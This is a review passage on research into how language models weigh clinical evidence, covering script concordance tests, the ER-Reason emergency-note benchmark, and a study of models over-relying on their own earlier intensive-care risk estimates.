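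These errors may come from the many examination questions on which developers have trained models. Such questions seldom mention a finding without a purpose, so a model may have learned to treat every new fact as a clue. This habit would still be harmful in practice, because hospital records are full of findings unrelated to the patient's illness, and a model that finds meaning in each of them will lead doctors toward the wrong disease.

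Extreme answers are harder to interpret. A model that answers "much more likely" where the panel prefers "more likely" may assign the same probability as the panel. In the invented example, this difference alone lowered the score by 17 points. McCoy and colleagues describe the pattern as overconfidence, and McCoy attributes it to training that rewards confident, helpful responses. That may be right, but the scale cannot show whether a model's probability estimates are too extreme or only its wording is.

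Researchers could separate how models use the rating scale from how they weigh findings by merging −2 with −1 and +2 with +1, then comparing models and doctors again on direction alone. Or they could ask for a probability before and after the new finding and compute the likelihood ratio the model implicitly applied. If the gap between models and doctors shrank a lot, much of it would have come from how they use the scale.

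The form of a question can change scores even when the medical content stays the same. Warner and colleagues shuffled the answer options of 100 questions that Kim and colleagues had written to exploit rigid thinking. Grok 4's scores varied by 11 points between runs, compared with 2 points when the order stayed fixed. This effect does not arise in script concordance tests, where the answers always run in order, but it is a reason not to treat every lost point as a medical error.

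Jiang and colleagues regard the test as a deliberately limited substitute for clinical reasoning. It covers one step, with a fixed set of answers, and a model's score does not measure how well the model handles uncertainty when it writes freely.

### Items made from real emergency notes

The 750 items come from medical education and use vignettes written for the purpose. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) bases similar items on the records of real patients in the emergency department of a large academic hospital. Emergency physicians turned the notes of 194 patients into cases, each with three to five possible diagnoses. Evidence such as a laboratory result or a scan arrives in stages. At each stage the test-taker rates from −2 to +2 how the new evidence affects a diagnosis, then ranks all the diagnoses again.

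Two other emergency physicians rated all 787 items independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The two chose exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time. This shows how much experienced doctors differ over the weight of a single finding, and it limits how well any model could agree with them.

With so few physicians, Mehandru and colleagues could not use the usual partial credit. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which compares the average distance between two sets of ratings with the distance that chance would produce:

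κ = 1 − (observed distance ÷ distance expected by chance)

If a model's ratings differ from the physicians' by 0.4 steps on average, and would differ by 1.2 steps by chance, κ is 1 − 0.4 ÷ 1.2, or 0.67. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A model rating of −2 where the physicians gave +2 counts four times as much as a rating of +1.

The table shows each model's agreement with the physicians, how many of its 787 ratings differed from "no change", and how often its final ranking put the right diagnosis first. The last column is explained below.

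| Model | κ | Ratings other than 0 | Final diagnosis correct | Correct when given the physicians' reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.69 | 429 | 65.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.68 | 354 | 69.6% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.68 | 323 | 70.1% | 88.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.67 | 374 | 62.4% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.66 | 418 | 63.4% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66 | 318 | 68.0% | 79.9% |
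| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 0.65 | 737 | 64.2% | 83.5% |
| Phi-4 | 0.54 | 672 | 49.5% | 77.3% |

Apart from Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, the models are hard to tell apart by how well they agree with the physicians. They differ much more in how often they change their estimates: GPT-5.2 Thinking did so in 41% of the items and Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking in 94%, yet their agreement with the physicians differed by only 0.02. The claim that models cannot leave an estimate unchanged therefore does not hold for all newer ones. Changing estimates less often does not make a model agree much better with the physicians, although the two models that changed theirs most often agreed least.

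The final ranking of diagnoses gives the best comparison with doctors. The two physicians' rankings had a correlation of 0.77 with each other, while the best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the one the physicians agreed on. The models do worse than a second emergency physician would, but far better than chance.

Longer reasoning did not help here. GPT-5.2 did equally well with and without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the diagnoses slightly worse with it. In the vignettes that Rao and colleagues used, reasoning models did better than the others. Longer reasoning may help more with textbook cases because they contain few irrelevant facts, whereas real notes contain many, and a model that reasons for longer has more time to find significance in them. This is a guess, and Mehandru and colleagues did not vary how long the models could reason.

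Mehandru and colleagues gave the models the physicians' written reasons for their ratings, which raised every model's scores. With all the reasons up to that point, GPT-5.2 Thinking got 88% of final diagnoses right, up from 70%. Mehandru and colleagues suggest that the models may have the medical knowledge but go wrong in structuring and updating their beliefs. But the reasons sometimes come close to giving the answer. In one, a physician explains that a blood clot in the lung does not usually cause abdominal tenderness, "making it the least likely diagnosis". That would help any reader rank the diagnoses, so the gain is weak evidence of what the models lacked. Mehandru and colleagues accept that the reasons may have worked partly by pointing to the relevant disease.

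They also found that the models' accuracy fell as evidence accumulated within a case, and think this was probably because early errors carried forward. Another of their results makes this doubtful as a general explanation. Seven of the eight models chose the right diagnosis less often when they received all the evidence at once than when they worked through it in stages. GPT-5.2 Thinking was right 62% of the time with all the evidence at once and 70% in stages. Working in stages seems to have helped more than it hurt, and accuracy may have fallen because later items were harder.

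### When a model sees its own earlier estimate

Hospital staff interpret each new result in light of earlier ones. A system that follows a patient over a day will usually have its previous assessment in front of it, and may rely on it too much. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested this with records of 2,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. Half of them later needed a ventilator and breathing tube. Each of these patients was matched with one who did not, of the same sex, on the same kind of ward and of nearly the same age.

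Zeng and Zhang took snapshots of each patient's measurements 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours after admission, leaving out any after the breathing machine had started, which gave 6,580 snapshots. At each one, the model estimated the patient's risk of needing the machine within the next 24 hours, once from the current measurements alone and once with its own previous estimate included.

In the 4,580 snapshots that had an earlier estimate, showing it made the new estimate less accurate in 46% and more accurate in 30%, and made no difference in the rest. On average, it increased the error by 3.6 percentage points and raised the estimates by 9.5 points. Zeng and Zhang repeated the experiment with other patients and another outcome, the need for drugs to raise dangerously low blood pressure, and got almost the same results (47% worse, 29% better).

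A model's earlier estimate and the patient's condition normally change together, so they also ran an experiment to separate the two. They kept the measurements the same and replaced the earlier estimate with an invented one of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Raising the invented estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26 points.

A 26-point difference may not be too large. Under Bayes's theorem, the starting estimate should matter a great deal. If a colleague had examined the patient thoroughly and the new measurements were uninformative, we should keep the colleague's estimate, so starting from 90% rather than 10% would make a difference of 80 points. The model could not have known that the starting estimate was made up.

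The better reason not to rely on the earlier estimate is that it contained no new facts. It came from the same model, and each snapshot already summarised the previous 24 hours, which at these times covered the patient's entire stay in intensive care. A model that adds its old estimate to this summary counts the old measurements twice. The first experiment, which used the model's real estimates, therefore shows a mistake more clearly than the second, even though the second produced the more striking result, a 26-point shift.

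### How far the result reaches

Most of these figures come from one model, Qwen3-8B, which was poor at estimating the risk to begin with. Its AUC was 0.545 without the earlier estimate and 0.541 with it, barely better than chance. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between each estimate and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), was 0.281 without its earlier estimates and 0.284 with them. Lower is better, and an estimate of 50% for every patient would have scored 0.25.

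The design made the task harder than it would be on a ward. The patients were matched in pairs by age, sex and ward, so the model could not use these enabling conditions to tell them apart. It also had only measurements and laboratory values, without the notes in which a nurse might record that a patient was tiring.

Someone who knows almost nothing about the answer is easily swayed, and has some reason to rely on any number offered. Stronger models may rely less on an earlier estimate because they can get more from the measurements. Zeng and Zhang tested eight open models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts), all far smaller than the leading commercial models. Each got worse more often than better when it saw its earlier estimate. The bias was smaller in the larger Qwen and Mistral models than in the smaller versions, but slightly greater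 in the larger MedGemma. The average error rose by between 0.4 and 3.6 points, with Qwen3-8B near the top of that range. The result is good evidence that small models misuse their own earlier estimates, but it is only a reason to check whether large models do too.

Qwen3-8B responded sensibly in some respects. When Zeng and Zhang altered the breathing measurements and kept the earlier estimate fixed, its estimates nearly always moved in the right direction, and moved further when the change was greater. Neutral information had no effect, and repeated information had almost none. The red herrings in the script concordance items did mislead much stronger models, probably because they looked relevant, unlike a measurement that has plainly stayed the same.

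But bad news moved the estimate further than good news did. Strong signs of deterioration raised it by 45 points on average, while equally strong signs of recovery lowered it by 26. Part of the difference arises because an estimate of 20%, for example, can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. After Zeng and Zhang adjusted for this, the imbalance reversed a little for slight changes but remained for moderate and strong ones.

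The models in ER-Reason may show the same tendency. GPT-5.2 got both the broad diagnosis and the decision to admit or discharge right for 87% of the sicker patients but only 37% of the less ill ones, and the other models also did much worse with the second group. Mehandru and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to judge patients sicker than they are. A doctor may act on a small chance of something terrible without believing that the chance is large. If a model has already inflated that chance, the doctor who reads its estimate will add her own caution on top.

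Zeng and Zhang tried two instructions, but neither solved the problem. One told the model to assess the current evidence first, and the other warned it that the earlier estimate might be wrong or out of date. Each reduced the earlier estimate's influence by a little over one point. Neither made the model's estimates more accurate, and the warning made them slightly less accurate.

A rule applied outside the model worked better. It accepted the estimate that used the earlier figure only when the change in the patient's breathing measurements pointed the same way, and otherwise used the estimate made without it. In a strict version, the share of harmful changes fell from 60% to 47%. But the rule accepted the estimate that used the earlier figure in fewer than 6% of the snapshots, and the results were still no more accurate on average than if the model had never seen its earlier estimates.

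### Do doctors do the same?

In psychology, anchoring means that people's estimates stay too close to a number or idea they started from. Zeng and Zhang warn against describing their result as a human kind of anchoring, since they measured only how the output depends on the input. The comparison is still useful because doctors are known to hold on to first impressions. The McMaster doctors, for example, seldom reached the right diagnosis if it was not among their first hypotheses.

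That result doesn't measure anchoring alone, because a doctor may miss the disease by clinging to her first idea or because she would not have recognised it anyway. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to plant the first idea, as Zeng and Zhang did with the earlier estimate and Afolabi and colleagues did with their false hints. Those hints usually misled leading commercial models, so small models are not the only ones susceptible to a planted answer.

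A fair comparison would give doctors and strong models the same patients, with and without a colleague's mistaken estimate, and measure how much the estimate changed their judgments. Neither ER-Reason nor the study by Zeng and Zhang did this. The strongest models in these tests of weighing evidence were GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nobody seems to have published script concordance scores for the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.
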